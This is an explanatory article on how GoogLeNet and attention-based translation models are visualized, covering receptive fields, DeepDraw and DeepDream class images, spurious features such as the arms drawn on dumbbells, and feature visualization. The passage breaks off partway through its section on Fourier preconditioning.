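# Visualizing GoogLeNet and neural machine translation models

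## The two networks and what there is to show

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights or parameters, are set by training on examples. Visualizing a network means turning some of the numbers in that calculation into something a person can look at. Two designs from 2014 became standard subjects for this work. One is GoogLeNet, an image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A team based mostly at Google built it and won that year's ImageNet classification contest. The other is a family of neural machine translation models, which use one network to process a sentence and another to generate its translation.

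Anyone with a trained copy of either network can print every number it computes, but the numbers have no labels. The designers choose how many there are and how they feed into one another. Training then determines what each one responds to, which need not be something a person has a word for. A year before GoogLeNet, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that without a clear understanding of how such networks work, developing better ones came down to trial and error.

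### Convolutions, channels and receptive fields

A colour photograph enters GoogLeNet as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolution slides a small window of weights, the filter, over this grid. At each position, the network multiplies every number under the window by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. GoogLeNet then replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is an activation, the number that one unit outputs for one input. A 3×3 filter with negative weights on its left side and positive weights of equal size on its right gives a large activation where a dark area meets a brighter one to its right, and roughly zero on an even patch of sky.

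Each filter is a learned detector that applies the same weights at every position in the image, and its activations form a grid called a channel. A layer has many channels, and a filter in the next layer spans all of them, so a 3×3 filter that receives 192 channels has 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 weights. One can print a first-layer filter as a small colour picture because its weights correspond to red, green and blue, but this doesn't work for a filter with 192 planes.

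Between some layers GoogLeNet shrinks the grid by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each 3×3 window and moves the window two steps at a time. Width and height halve, and each remaining activation depends on a larger part of the photograph. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, define the receptive field as the size of the input region that produces a given feature, and derive a formula for it:

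```
r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)
```

Here k_l is the width of the window in layer l, and s_1, s_2 and so on are the steps by which the windows of the earlier layers move. GoogLeNet's first filters are 7 pixels wide and move 2 pixels at a time, so the receptive field after that layer is 7 pixels. The pooling layer that follows has a window of 3 and adds (3 − 1) × 2 = 4 pixels, for a total of 11. The steps multiply together, so later layers add much more than early ones. Where a network splits into branches that line up, the receptive field is the largest among the branches.

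A unit's theoretical receptive field is an upper limit on the region that can influence it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the pixels with real influence fill only a fraction of that region, and that their influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve. Araujo and colleagues attribute this to central pixels having more paths through the network to the unit than pixels at the edge. A box drawn around the full receptive field will therefore usually overstate what the unit depends on.

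### GoogLeNet from photograph to class scores

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) lists the whole network in a single table of layers. The network begins with two ordinary convolution stages. The first applies 64 filters of 7×7 to produce a 112×112 grid, which pooling reduces to 56×56. The second applies 64 filters of 1×1, which mix the channels at each position separately, and then 192 filters of 3×3. Pooling then reduces the grid to 28×28, with 192 channels.

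Nine Inception modules follow, named 3a, 3b, 4a to 4e, 5a and 5b (mixed3a to mixed5b in some sources). Each one passes its input through four parallel branches and joins the results into one stack of channels. Three branches end in 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters, and the fourth pools its input and then applies 1×1 filters. In module 3a the branches contribute 64, 128, 32 and 32 channels, 256 in all.

Large filters over many channels need many weights and much computation, so GoogLeNet puts a layer of 1×1 filters in front of them to reduce the number of channels. Producing 32 channels with 5×5 filters from the 192 input channels of 3a would take 192 × 32 × 25 = 153,600 weights. GoogLeNet first reduces the 192 channels to 16 and applies the 5×5 filters to those, which takes 3,072 + 12,800 = 15,872 weights, about a tenth as many. Szegedy and colleagues aimed to use at most 1.5 billion multiply-adds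 per image, and their network has a twelfth of the parameters of the 2012 contest winner.

"Going Deeper with Convolutions" also bases the branches on the expectation that units with correlated activations sit at the same place in the image in lower layers, where 1×1 filters can cover them, and spread over wider patches in higher layers. But the paper says the three filter sizes were chosen more for convenience than from necessity, and that it is questionable whether the network owes its quality to the principles behind it. A channel's position in the module is therefore little guide to what it responds to, except that a channel from the 5×5 branch has a wider window than one from the 1×1 branch.

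After 5b, the network averages each 7×7 grid down to one number, which leaves 1,024 numbers. A last layer turns these into 1,000 class scores, called logits. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The usual count of 22 layers comes from two layers with weights in each module, three in the opening stages, and the last layer.

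Szegedy and colleagues worried that the training signal would not reach the early layers of such a deep network, so they attached two small auxiliary classifiers, at 4a and 4d. Each predicted the same 1,000 classes as the main output, and its errors counted towards the total with a weight of 0.3. The team removed both classifiers after training, but the large diagram of the network in their paper still includes them, so it shows two branches that the working classifier does not have.

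GoogLeNet's winning contest entry had a top-5 error of 6.67%, the share of images for which its five best guesses didn't include the right class. The entry averaged the predictions of seven networks over 144 croppings of each image. But a picture of the inside of GoogLeNet normally shows only one network, and one network with one cropping had a top-5 error of 10.07%.

### How much there is to display

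The sizes below come from the table in Szegedy et al., and the last column is calculated from that table using the formula in Araujo et al.

| Module | Output grid | Channels | Activations for one image | Receptive field, pixels across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 28×28 | 256 | 200,704 | 59 |
| 3b | 28×28 | 480 | 376,320 | 91 |
| 4a | 14×14 | 512 | 100,352 | 171 |
| 4b | 14×14 | 512 | 100,352 | 235 |
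| 4c | 14×14 | 512 | 100,352 | 299 |
| 4d | 14×14 | 528 | 103,488 | 363 |
| 4e | 14×14 | 832 | 163,072 | 427 |
| 5a | 7×7 | 832 | 40,768 | 587 |
| 5b | 7×7 | 1,024 | 50,176 | 715 |
| All nine | | 5,488 | 1,235,584 | |

The photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, and the modules output about eight times as many. The parameters in the same table add up to about 6.8 million. The figure of 5,488 channels is an undercount because it excludes the opening stages and 1,472 channels in the reduction layers inside the modules.

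What a channel responds to is fixed after training, so a picture made for it can be reused. But viewing all 5,488 pictures for five seconds each would take more than seven hours. Activations change with every photograph, so any display of them has to be remade each time. Activations are concentrated in the early modules and channels in the later ones. Modules 3a and 3b hold 47% of the activations and 13% of the channels, while 5a and 5b hold 7% of the activations and 34% of the channels. From 4b onwards the receptive field is wider than the photograph, so in principle a single unit there can depend on almost any pixel.

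### The translation model

A translation model first has to turn words into numbers. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) built an English-to-French model that uses the 30,000 most frequent words of each language and a single marker for all remaining words. Each word has a vector of 620 numbers, which training adjusts along with the model's other parameters.

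A recurrent network processes these vectors one at a time. At each word, it combines the current word vector with the previous hidden state to compute a new hidden state, which is the vector it carries to the next word. The encoder is the recurrent network that processes the source sentence. The decoder is another recurrent network that produces the translation word by word, using each word as input to the next step.

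In the plain version of this design, the encoder compresses the sentence into one vector, whose size is the same whatever the sentence's length, and the decoder works from that vector. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used this version for the same language pair. Each hidden layer of its model had 1,000 nodes, according to *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015).

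Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that this was a bottleneck and trained a plain model alongside their own. When trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the plain model scored 17.82 BLEU on the test set and theirs scored 26.75. BLEU measures overlap with human translations. The plain model's score also dropped sharply as sentences grew longer. Sutskever and colleagues, who used several layers and a different kind of recurrent unit, reported no difficulty with long sentences, so the bottleneck was probably less severe in some versions of the plain design.

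The remedy was attention. The encoder in Bahdanau and colleagues' model consists of two recurrent networks, one running through the sentence forwards and the other backwards, each with a hidden state of 1,000 numbers. Joining the two states at word j gives a vector h_j of 2,000 numbers, and the model keeps all of these vectors instead of only the last. The decoder has a hidden state of 1,000 numbers, s_i after target word i. Before writing that word it goes through three steps:

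```
e_ij = a(s_(i−1), h_j)
α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)
c_i  = Σ_j α_ij h_j
```

The function a is a small network that compares the decoder's previous hidden state with the vector at source position j and returns a score. The middle line applies a softmax over the source positions, which turns the scores into attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three source words give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The last line uses these weights to compute the context vector c_i as a weighted sum of the encoder's vectors. The decoder computes its new hidden state from c_i, its previous hidden state and the word just written. It then gives each word in the vocabulary a probability, and a search over several partial translations picks out a likely sentence.

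Training used pairs of sentences without word alignments (labels for which source word corresponds to which target word), so any correspondence the weights show emerged because it helped the translation. Each h_j holds information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on word j and its neighbours, so a weight of 0.67 on position j does not mean that two thirds of the information came from word j.

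The attention calculation also varies between models. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) stacked four recurrent layers of 1,000 cells and computed the attention weights from the decoder's current hidden state instead of the previous one. They also tried simpler scoring functions, including the dot product of the decoder and encoder states. Attention weights from their model and from Bahdanau and colleagues' can look alike when plotted, but they come from different points in the computation.

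For a 20-word sentence with a 20-word translation, the 2014 model with attention produces 40,000 numbers in the encoder's vectors, 20,000 in the decoder's hidden states and 400 attention weights. The weights are less than 1% of the total, but they are the only part with readable axes, with source words along one side and target words along the other. This largely explains why Bahdanau and colleagues drew the weights as a shaded grid and did not draw the other 60,000 numbers.

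### What became of the two designs

Neither design is current. Google released a second version of Inception in 2015, a third in 2016 and a fourth in 2017, and the original became known as Inception v1. Translation moved to the transformer, a 2017 design that relies on attention instead of recurrence. Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, attributes the move to speed, because a recurrent network cannot compute a hidden state until it has computed all the earlier ones, which slows down both training and use. The transformer still has attention from the translation to the source sentence, and adds attention within each sentence, so the three equations from the recurrent model are still in use.

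Researchers still study GoogLeNet, though hardly anyone would now pick it to classify photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, used it to show how a classifier builds up from layer to layer, although the network already had successors. The article's appendix has images for all the network's channels. One practical reason to keep using an old network is that researchers with a new method can check their results against pictures other people have already made of the same units.

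### What a picture can show

Some pictures, like the diagrams in the GoogLeNet and attention papers, show the order of the operations, the sizes of the grids or vectors, and what feeds into what. These are easy to draw accurately because the designers chose the steps themselves. They leave out everything the network learned, so a copy of GoogLeNet with random weights has the same diagram as one that can tell a Siberian husky from an Eskimo dog.

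A picture can instead show what a unit responds to. One method is to search a collection of photographs for those that activate the unit most. Another is feature visualization, which optimizes an image to produce a large value for a chosen unit, channel or class score. Such a picture describes the trained network in general, not its response to a particular photograph.

Attribution scores each part of a particular input by how much it contributed to a particular output. Zeiler and Fergus did this by covering portions of a photograph and recording how the classifier's output changed. *Feature Visualization* points out that some of the literature had used "feature visualization" to mean attribution, so an older picture with that label may show attribution.

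Feature visualization and attribution can both use the gradient of a network's output with respect to its input. Back-propagation, the procedure used in training, computes how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. With the weights fixed, it can also compute how a class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied this to a shallower ImageNet classifier in two ways.

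To picture a class, they started from a blank image I and repeatedly changed it in the direction that raised the score S_c of class c, looking for the image that maximizes

```
S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²
```

The subtracted term penalizes large pixel values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a simple case of regularization, which here means any constraint that keeps an optimized image from filling with noise. The objective uses the logit rather than the probability because an image can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the scores of the others. *Feature Visualization* also reports better images from logits, but says the reason may instead be that a softmax is harder to optimize through.

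For attribution, Simonyan and colleagues took a real photograph I₀ and approximated the score near it by a straight-line formula:

```
S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b,   where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀
```

Each pixel has three entries in w, one per colour. The largest absolute value among them becomes the pixel's brightness in a saliency map, and computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network. To test the maps, the team used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on more than class labels. That is respectable for a method trained on class labels alone, and it shows that the maps carry information about where objects are. It does not show that the maps are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the network computes. If a classifier recognized boats by the water around them, a faithful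 map would highlight the water and do badly in the contest.

These methods suit GoogLeNet much better than the translation model. The gradient of a class score with respect to a photograph has one number for every number in the photograph, so it is already an image, as is the result of the optimization. A person can look at either and at least start to judge it. In the translation model, the same gradient has 620 numbers for each word, which someone has to reduce to a single score per word before drawing it. Optimizing the input works even less well, because the result is a point in a 620-dimensional space that need not be near any actual word's vector.

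Hidden states are even further from anything visible. The activations of a GoogLeNet channel keep the layout of the photograph, so one can lay them over it to see where the channel responded. The order of the 1,000 numbers in a decoder's hidden state is arbitrary, because renumbering the units and rearranging the weights to match would leave every translation the same. The order of the bars in a bar chart, or of the cells in a coloured strip, therefore means nothing. Showing a hidden state to a person requires material from outside it, such as other sentences that produce similar states, or a projection of many such vectors onto a flat map. The resulting picture depends on both the network and the choice of that material, and the viewer cannot easily tell which of them produced a given feature.

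## Øygard's images of GoogLeNet's 1,000 classes

The 1,000 class scores are the only named units in GoogLeNet, so they are a natural place to start visualizing it. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues visualized a network's class scores using gradient ascent, a step-by-step optimization method. They took the method from a 2009 report by Erhan and colleagues, who had applied it to networks trained without labels, where nobody knows in advance which unit corresponds to which object.

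Gradient ascent easily raises a score but seldom produces recognizable images. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) described the usual results as "hacks": extreme pixel values, fine regular patterns, and copies of common motifs without overall structure. They called the 2013 class images, which were regularized only by a penalty on large pixel values, "slightly discernible". Much of the work in 2015 went into finding better constraints.

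### Bananas and dumbbells

In June 2015, three Google engineers published *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a blog post named after GoogLeNet's Inception architecture. To produce an image of a banana, they started from random noise and adjusted it little by little to raise a network's score for "banana". This didn't work well until they also required the image to have statistics like those of natural photographs, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. They were surprised that a network trained only to tell classes apart held so much of the information needed to generate images of them.

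Mordvintsev and colleagues proposed using such images to check training. A fork needs a handle and two to four tines, but its colour and orientation shouldn't matter, and an image of the "fork" class might show whether the network had learned this distinction. As an example of failure, their post includes four dumbbell images from "one neural net we designed", in which the dumbbells have muscular arms attached. They concluded that the network had not fully captured what a dumbbell is, and said that maybe it had never been shown one without an arm holding it.

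The post did not give a procedure for making class images. *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), published on 1 July, included code for a different kind of picture, made by amplifying a whole layer's activations. Audun Øygard then published a method for class images in a post called "Visualizing GoogLeNet Classes" and a notebook, *DeepDraw*, which he based on Google's code and on modifications by Kyle McDonald. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the repository to 25 July 2015. It uses a trained copy of GoogLeNet that anyone could download with the Caffe software library, and it links to an album of images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

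### The algorithm, step by step

The *DeepDraw* repository also has code for drawing two classes in one picture, and the procedure below comes from that code. The starting image is 350 pixels square and nearly white: every colour value is 250 out of 255, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 8. The code then repeats these steps:

1. Take a crop of 224×224 pixels, at a random offset from the point where the class should appear.
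2. Run the network forward to a classifier layer to get the 1,000 scores.
3. At that layer, set the gradient to 1 for the chosen class and to 0 for the other 999.
4. Run the network backward to the pixels, which gives the gradient g.
5. Divide g by its mean absolute value, multiply it by a step size, and add it to the crop.
6. Clip every colour value to the range from 0 to 255.
7. Blur the crop and paste it back into the image.

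With x for the crop, η for the step size and σ for the width of the blur, one round is

```
g = ∂S_c/∂x
x ← blur( clip( x + η · g / mean|g| ), σ )
```

The 1 in step 3 selects which class score to differentiate. That score's derivative is 1 with respect to itself and 0 with respect to the other scores, so the backward pass returns the derivative of that one score with respect to every pixel. Different numbers in this step would produce a different kind of picture, even if the rest of the code stayed the same.

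Because the gradient is divided by its mean absolute value, a step size of 6 changes the colour values in the crop by 6 on average before clipping, however large or small the raw gradient is. Without this division, Øygard would have needed a separate step size for each class, and probably for different stages of a run. Clipping stops the optimization from using colour values that no picture can contain.

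The crop is necessary because the picture is larger than GoogLeNet's 224×224-pixel input. Its random position also works as regularization, because shifting the picture by a few pixels disrupts fine patterns that raise a score only when they line up exactly with the steps by which the network's windows move. *Feature Visualization* calls this general approach transformation robustness and reports that even small random shifts are very effective.

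The code runs in four stages. The picture sizes below follow from the starting size and the enlargement factors.

| Stage | Classifier that supplies the score | Picture | Steps | Blur width σ, pixels | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Final | 350×350 | 190 | 2.5 to 0.78 | 6 |
| 2 | Final | 420×420 | 150 | 0.94 to 0.78 | 6 |
| 3 | Auxiliary, at 4d | 504×504 | 150 | 0.94 to 0.44 | 3 |
| 4 | Auxiliary, at 4a | 504×504 | 10 | 0.44 to 0.304 | 3 |

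The blur determines how much detail the image can contain. At a width of 2.5 pixels, a pixel keeps about 2.5% of its own value after one blur and takes the rest from its surroundings, so only large shapes remain after the early steps. At 0.304 pixels, it keeps about 98%. Yosinski and colleagues, who used the same kind of blur, point out that repeated narrow blurs amount to one wide one. The width grows with the square root of the number of repetitions, so 150 blurs of 0.78 pixels equal a single blur of nearly 10 pixels. A stripe will fade during the second stage unless the gradient keeps restoring it.

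The code twice enlarges the picture by a factor of 1.2 but keeps the crop the same size, so the crop covers 64% of the picture's width at first and 44% at the end. The later steps therefore work on smaller parts of the object and add finer detail. Repetition is a likely side effect, because if a crop contains only an animal's flank, drawing another eye there may be the quickest way to raise the animal's score.

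The code includes no explanation of why the target moves to the auxiliary classifiers, the two small side branches that Szegedy and colleagues used in training and then removed. Fewer layers separate these classifiers from the pixels, so their scores probably depend more on texture and less on the arrangement of parts. Raising these scores late, with half the step size, would then sharpen fur or feathers without moving the figure. But 160 of the 500 steps therefore raise scores that GoogLeNet doesn't compute when it classifies images, so the finished picture is partly shaped by branches used only in training.

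The code also produces the plain background. Most of the early crops fall near the middle of the picture, so the area outside them keeps the white of the starting image. The white surroundings are therefore not evidence that GoogLeNet ignores context.

In *Drawing with GoogLeNet* (2015), Øygard used the two-class version to make what looks like a gorilla playing a French horn. The code places the centre of the gorilla 25 pixels above the centre of the horn and alternates between the two classes, one step at a time. Nothing in the code refers to playing or holding. Øygard put the animal and the instrument together, though the network may have contributed a little to the scene, because the two crops overlap and the image of each class has to fit around the other.

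### Blurring the image or the gradient

In its chart of regularization methods, *Feature Visualization* credits Øygard with introducing "gradient blurring". However, the two-class code blurs the image, not the gradient, after each step. Øygard's later post, *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016), also describes blurring the image between iterations. An earlier version of the code may have blurred the gradient.

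Blurring the image removes fine detail at every step, including detail that the network responds to strongly. Blurring the gradient only slows the growth of fine detail, so a fine pattern still forms if the gradient favors it for enough steps. *Feature Visualization* treats blurring the gradient as changing the route the optimization takes, and doubts that it counts as regularization. The article's own images come from a related approach, optimization in the Fourier basis.

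When a *DeepDraw* image lacks fine texture, the blur may have removed it. A Gaussian blur also softens sharp edges by mixing the colours on either side of an outline. In *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (2016), Mike Tyka, one of the three engineers behind "Inceptionism", replaced the Gaussian blur with a bilateral filter. This filter also averages each pixel with its neighbours, but gives less weight to neighbours of a very different colour, so it smooths noise within a region and largely preserves outlines. Tyka applied it to GoogLeNet classes including the leatherback turtle, the tarantula and the artichoke, and credited Øygard and McDonald as among the first to use filters this way. But the filter makes images more legible by adding an assumption that pictures have flat regions with crisp borders, and it will produce some of both by itself.

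### How DeepDream differs

Many people know these methods through DeepDream, whose pictures of clouds turning into animals spread widely in 2015. Google's notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, loads the same trained GoogLeNet and takes the same kind of normalized gradient steps, but nobody chooses a class. The user supplies a photograph and picks a layer, and the code increases the overall size of that layer's activations. In terms of the activations a_k, it climbs

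```
½ Σ_k a_k²,   whose derivative with respect to a_k is a_k
```

In DeepDream's code, a single line copies the layer's activations into the place where *DeepDraw* writes a 1 and 999 zeros. Suppose three units have activations of 4, 1 and 0. DeepDream pushes them up with strengths of 4, 1 and 0, so the most active unit gets the strongest push and the inactive unit gets none. If a cloud slightly activates a unit that detects birds, the next version of the cloud activates it more, and after some rounds a bird appears in the sky.

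Google's version works through four sizes of the photograph, each 1.4 times the last, with ten steps at each size. It shifts the image randomly by up to 32 pixels at every step and doesn't blur it. Low layers add strokes and simple ornamental patterns, and high layers add whole objects.

A DeepDream picture therefore depends on both the photograph and the network. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects. According to the notebook, many pictures in the original post came from a network trained on MIT's collection of places rather than the ImageNet classifier.

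The ImageNet version is known for the dogs in its images. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* (2020) traces them to the contest's organizers, who included many dog breeds from 2012 on to test fine distinctions as well as coarse ones. Dogs make up about 12% of the contest's data. The explanation is persuasive, since networks trained on places or cars produce other structures, but it relies on comparing data and pictures after the fact. A direct test would be to train the same network on fewer dog images and count how often dogs appear in its pictures.

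### Single units in a shallow and a deeper network

In *Peeking inside Convnets*, Øygard applied his method to units inside a network rather than class scores. He began with VGG-S, a classifier with five convolutional layers, and optimized a random image to activate one position of one channel in the fifth. He also let a small part of each negative sum through, because otherwise a blank starting image usually gives a gradient of zero.

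Many of the results are easy to name, and Øygard reports a spaniel's head, a bird's head, a coastline, pitched roofs and brass instruments. By his count, about 50 of the 512 channels respond to some feature of dogs, and he found only one that clearly responds to cats. He alone made the count, by eye, but the share of channels that respond to dogs is close to the share of dogs in the training data, which is 12%.

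Øygard could not interpret some images until he looked up the photographs that most strongly activated the same channels. These photographs showed grids in one case and out-of-focus backgrounds in another. Optimized images can also correct an interpretation based on photographs alone. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel for which the nine most strongly activating photographs all show dog faces, but the channel also responds to flowers, and traces of flowers appear in its optimized images.

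An image can also mislead by leaving out something the network has learned. One of Øygard's pictures shows a collar beneath a flesh-coloured blob where the face should be. He suggested that VGG-S might not have learned faces in detail, or that the blob might be an artifact of his method. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because Yosinski and colleagues found a channel that responds to human, cat and lion faces in another five-layer ImageNet network, even though ImageNet has no class for faces.

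The same procedure gave worse results in GoogLeNet. Images for channels in layer 4c had more detail than those from VGG-S but looked psychedelic and unreal. The centre of each image usually seemed to be a good picture of what the channel detects, while the edges filled with random details. Images from VGG-16, another deeper network, were also hard to interpret.

Øygard hypothesized that each layer discards details that don't matter for recognition, such as pose and lighting. Making an image runs the layers in reverse, so the optimization has to fill in the missing details at every layer. The details filled in at one layer may not agree with those at another, so each layer adds some "structural noise". Five layers add little, but in a deep network the noise may overpower the figure. He did not test the idea and said that more investigation might be needed.

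Comparing VGG-S with GoogLeNet can't show whether noise accumulates with depth, because the networks differ in much more than depth. Layer 4c has a receptive field of 299 pixels, but Luo and colleagues found that pixels far from the centre of a receptive field have little influence on the unit. The unit can therefore activate strongly with almost any pattern near the edge, which would explain a good centre and random edges without any accumulation of noise. GoogLeNet's class scores are also computed deeper in the network than 4c, so noise that grew with depth should have spoiled the class images even more. However, the class images were made with a different schedule, and the auxiliary classifiers helped to produce them.

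A stronger reason for doubt came in 2017, when *Feature Visualization* published images for every channel of the same network and recommended that readers look at layer 4c. Since the network was just as deep as before, much of the distortion in Øygard's images must have come from how he made them, although deep networks may still need stronger constraints for the reason he gave.

### What the dumbbell images are evidence of

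The arms on the dumbbells remain the best-known finding from these pictures. Mordvintsev and colleagues concluded that the network treats arms as part of a dumbbell. They also offered a guess about its training photographs, but didn't report counting them.

The images support the conclusion about the network fairly well. The optimization changes pixels in directions that raise the dumbbell score, and the constraint on natural statistics favours smooth pictures in general, not arms. If arms keep appearing, arm-like shapes very probably raise the score. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reached a similar result by another method. The method finds the direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to a concept, then measures whether moving in that direction raises a class score. Using 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine, the paper found that arms were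 more important for the dumbbell class than the other concepts tested.

Neither result shows that the network had never been trained on a dumbbell without an arm. Training rewards a network for using any evidence that helps separate the classes, and an arm can help without appearing in every photograph. Suppose, hypothetically, that a lifter's arm appeared in 30% of the dumbbell photographs and 2% of all the others. An arm would then multiply the odds of "dumbbell" by 15. Because adding an arm would raise the score, the optimized image could include one even though 70% of the dumbbell photographs had none. An image that maximizes a score is therefore a poor guide to what was typical in the training data.

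The direct way to find out is to look at the training photographs. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) did this for a similar case. Its method groups images that activate a layer in similar ways, and one group consisted of people holding fish. This led the researchers to inspect the training images for the tench, a freshwater fish, almost all of which show people holding the fish.

Testing whether the arms cause mistakes requires real photographs. For 100 ImageNet classes, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collected photographs that contain a suspicious feature but not the object itself, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. Classifiers consistently labelled these as the missing object, including recent classifiers that weren't used to find the features, so the paper attributes the errors mainly to the training set. The equivalent test for dumbbells would use photographs of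 lifters' arms with empty hands. Photographs of dumbbells lying on a floor would also show whether the network needs arms to recognize a dumbbell or is only helped by them.

All of this assumes that the four published images are typical of what the method produces. The team didn't report in the post how many images they made. If arms appeared in only 20% of runs, 20 runs would produce about four images with arms, and a reader who saw only those four would think that arms always appear. Even one genuine image shows that an arm-like pattern can accompany a high score in this network, but an unselected set is needed to show how often this happens.

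Øygard wrote in *Drawing with GoogLeNet* that his mixed scenes were the best of a number he had tried, and that his attempts to combine two animal classes into new monsters mostly failed. Choosing the most recognizable pictures discards those that score highly but that no person would recognize, which are also evidence about the network. The remaining pictures make the network's classes look more like human concepts than they may be.

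Øygard's album is better evidence in this respect because it covers all 1,000 classes, so none could be left out for coming out badly. It still has only one picture per class, which may show just one of the many views that raise the score. *Feature Visualization* later used diversity terms to try to address this. The settings also involve selection, since blur widths such as 0.78 and 0.304 don't follow from any theory, and Øygard wrote that he reduced the blur gradually to get natural-looking images.

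## An image for every channel of GoogLeNet

Øygard's album has a picture for the score of each of GoogLeNet's 1,000 named classes. The 5,488 channels in the nine Inception modules are unnamed. In November 2017, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published *Feature Visualization*, with an appendix of optimized images for all of these channels. The article also explains the choices behind the images. Several of these choices affect what a viewer will think a channel responds to.

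### The number to maximize

An optimized image depends first on which number the optimization raises. With layer_n[x, y, z] for the activation of channel z at position (x, y) in layer n, Olah and his co-authors distinguish five objectives:

| Objective | Number to raise | What the image represents |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | layer_n[x, y, z] | One channel at one position |
| Channel | Σ_(x,y) layer_n[x, y, z] | One channel at all positions |
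| Layer (DeepDream) | Σ_(x,y,z) layer_n[x, y, z]² | Whatever already activates the layer |
| Class logit | S_c | Evidence for class c |
| Class probability | exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k) | Evidence for class c relative to the other classes |

They used the channel objective for most of their images. In module 3a, this objective adds up a channel's activations at 784 positions. Each activation depends on a region at most 59 pixels across, so the image fills with copies of one texture. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), a later article in the same journal, says the copies appear because every pixel is close to the centre of several units' receptive fields. Since the repetition comes from the objective, it is not evidence that the channel responds to repeating patterns.

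The neuron objective concentrates on a single position, but the viewer then can't separate the part of the picture that activates the unit from the filler around it. Øygard's images for layer 4c, with their good centres and random edges, had this problem. The 2018 article offers a remedy, which is to give each pixel an opacity, place the picture over a different random background at every step, and change the objective to

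```
new objective = old objective × (1 − mean opacity)
```

Parts of the picture that matter little to the unit then become transparent.

For classes, logits gave better-looking images than probabilities, which can also rise when the other classes' scores fall. Taking the logarithm of the probability shows how strong this effect is:

```
log p_c = S_c − log Σ_k exp(S_k)
∂ log p_c / ∂S_c = 1 − p_c
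∂ log p_c / ∂S_k = −p_k   for every other class k
```

Suppose the chosen class has a probability of 0.3 and one rival has 0.6. Maximizing the log probability of the chosen class pushes its score up with strength 0.7 and the rival's score down with strength 0.6. Much of the change to the picture may therefore come from removing evidence for the rival. The logit objective has no terms that push rival scores down.

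The problem could instead be that a softmax is hard to optimize through. In that case, optimizing the logarithm of the probability should help, as it does when researchers make adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Olah and his co-authors tried this and saw no improvement over raw probabilities.

### Noise, and three ways to suppress it

If nothing constrains the image, gradient ascent produces fine-grained noise that activates the channel strongly. A long enough run also brings out some of what the channel detects in photographs, but the noise dominates. Olah and his co-authors did not fully understand why, but they suspected convolutions and pooling layers whose windows move more than one pixel at a time.

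GoogLeNet's first layer shows how this could happen. Its 7-pixel filters move 2 pixels at a time, so pixels along a row alternate between lying under four windows and three. In two dimensions, a pixel lies under 16, 12 or 9 windows. The backward pass adds up one contribution per window, so even if all the contributions were equal, the gradient would have a checkerboard pattern. Max-pooling layers make the gradient patchier because they pass it only to the largest activation in each window.

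*Feature Visualization* sorts the remedies into three families. One family, frequency penalties, targets the noise directly. One version penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, and another blurs the image at every step, as Øygard's code did. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns from broad to fine, and blurring weakens the finer waves more. Hairs and narrow stripes also consist partly of fine waves, so a channel that detects fine texture may look as if it detects soft blobs.

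Transformation robustness adds random rotation and rescaling to the random shifts in Øygard's code. It introduces little content of its own, but it softens any detail whose exact position or angle affects the channel's activation.

Learned priors use a second network that has been exposed to many photographs. *Feature Visualization* credits Nguyen and colleagues with the version from 2016 that uses a generator, a network trained to turn a vector v into a realistic picture G(v). The optimization changes v instead of the pixels. With a for the activation to raise, it looks for

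```
v* = argmax_v a(G(v))
```

These are the most photorealistic of the optimized images, because the generator can draw little other than realistic images. For the same reason, it may be unclear which parts of a picture come from the classifier and which from the generator. For example, a generator trained on photographs in which weightlifters hold most of the dumbbells might draw an arm with every dumbbell, even if the classifier's dumbbell score did not depend on arms.

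### How a Fourier basis changes the direction of ascent

The biggest technical contribution of the 2017 article is a change of variables, which it calls preconditioning. Gradient ascent moves in the direction that raises the objective most for a step of a given length. That direction depends on how length is measured. The usual measure adds up the squared changes in each pixel, so a broad patch of light and a fine checkerboard count as equally long steps if they change the pixels by the same amounts. Photographs contain many more broad patches of light than fine checkerboards.

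Olah and his co-authors optimized wave coefficients instead of pixels, and scaled them so that all waves have equal energy in typical images. One step then works as follows:

1. The code computes the image as x = M u. Here u holds one coefficient per wave, and M multiplies each coefficient by the wave's typical strength w_k and adds up the waves.
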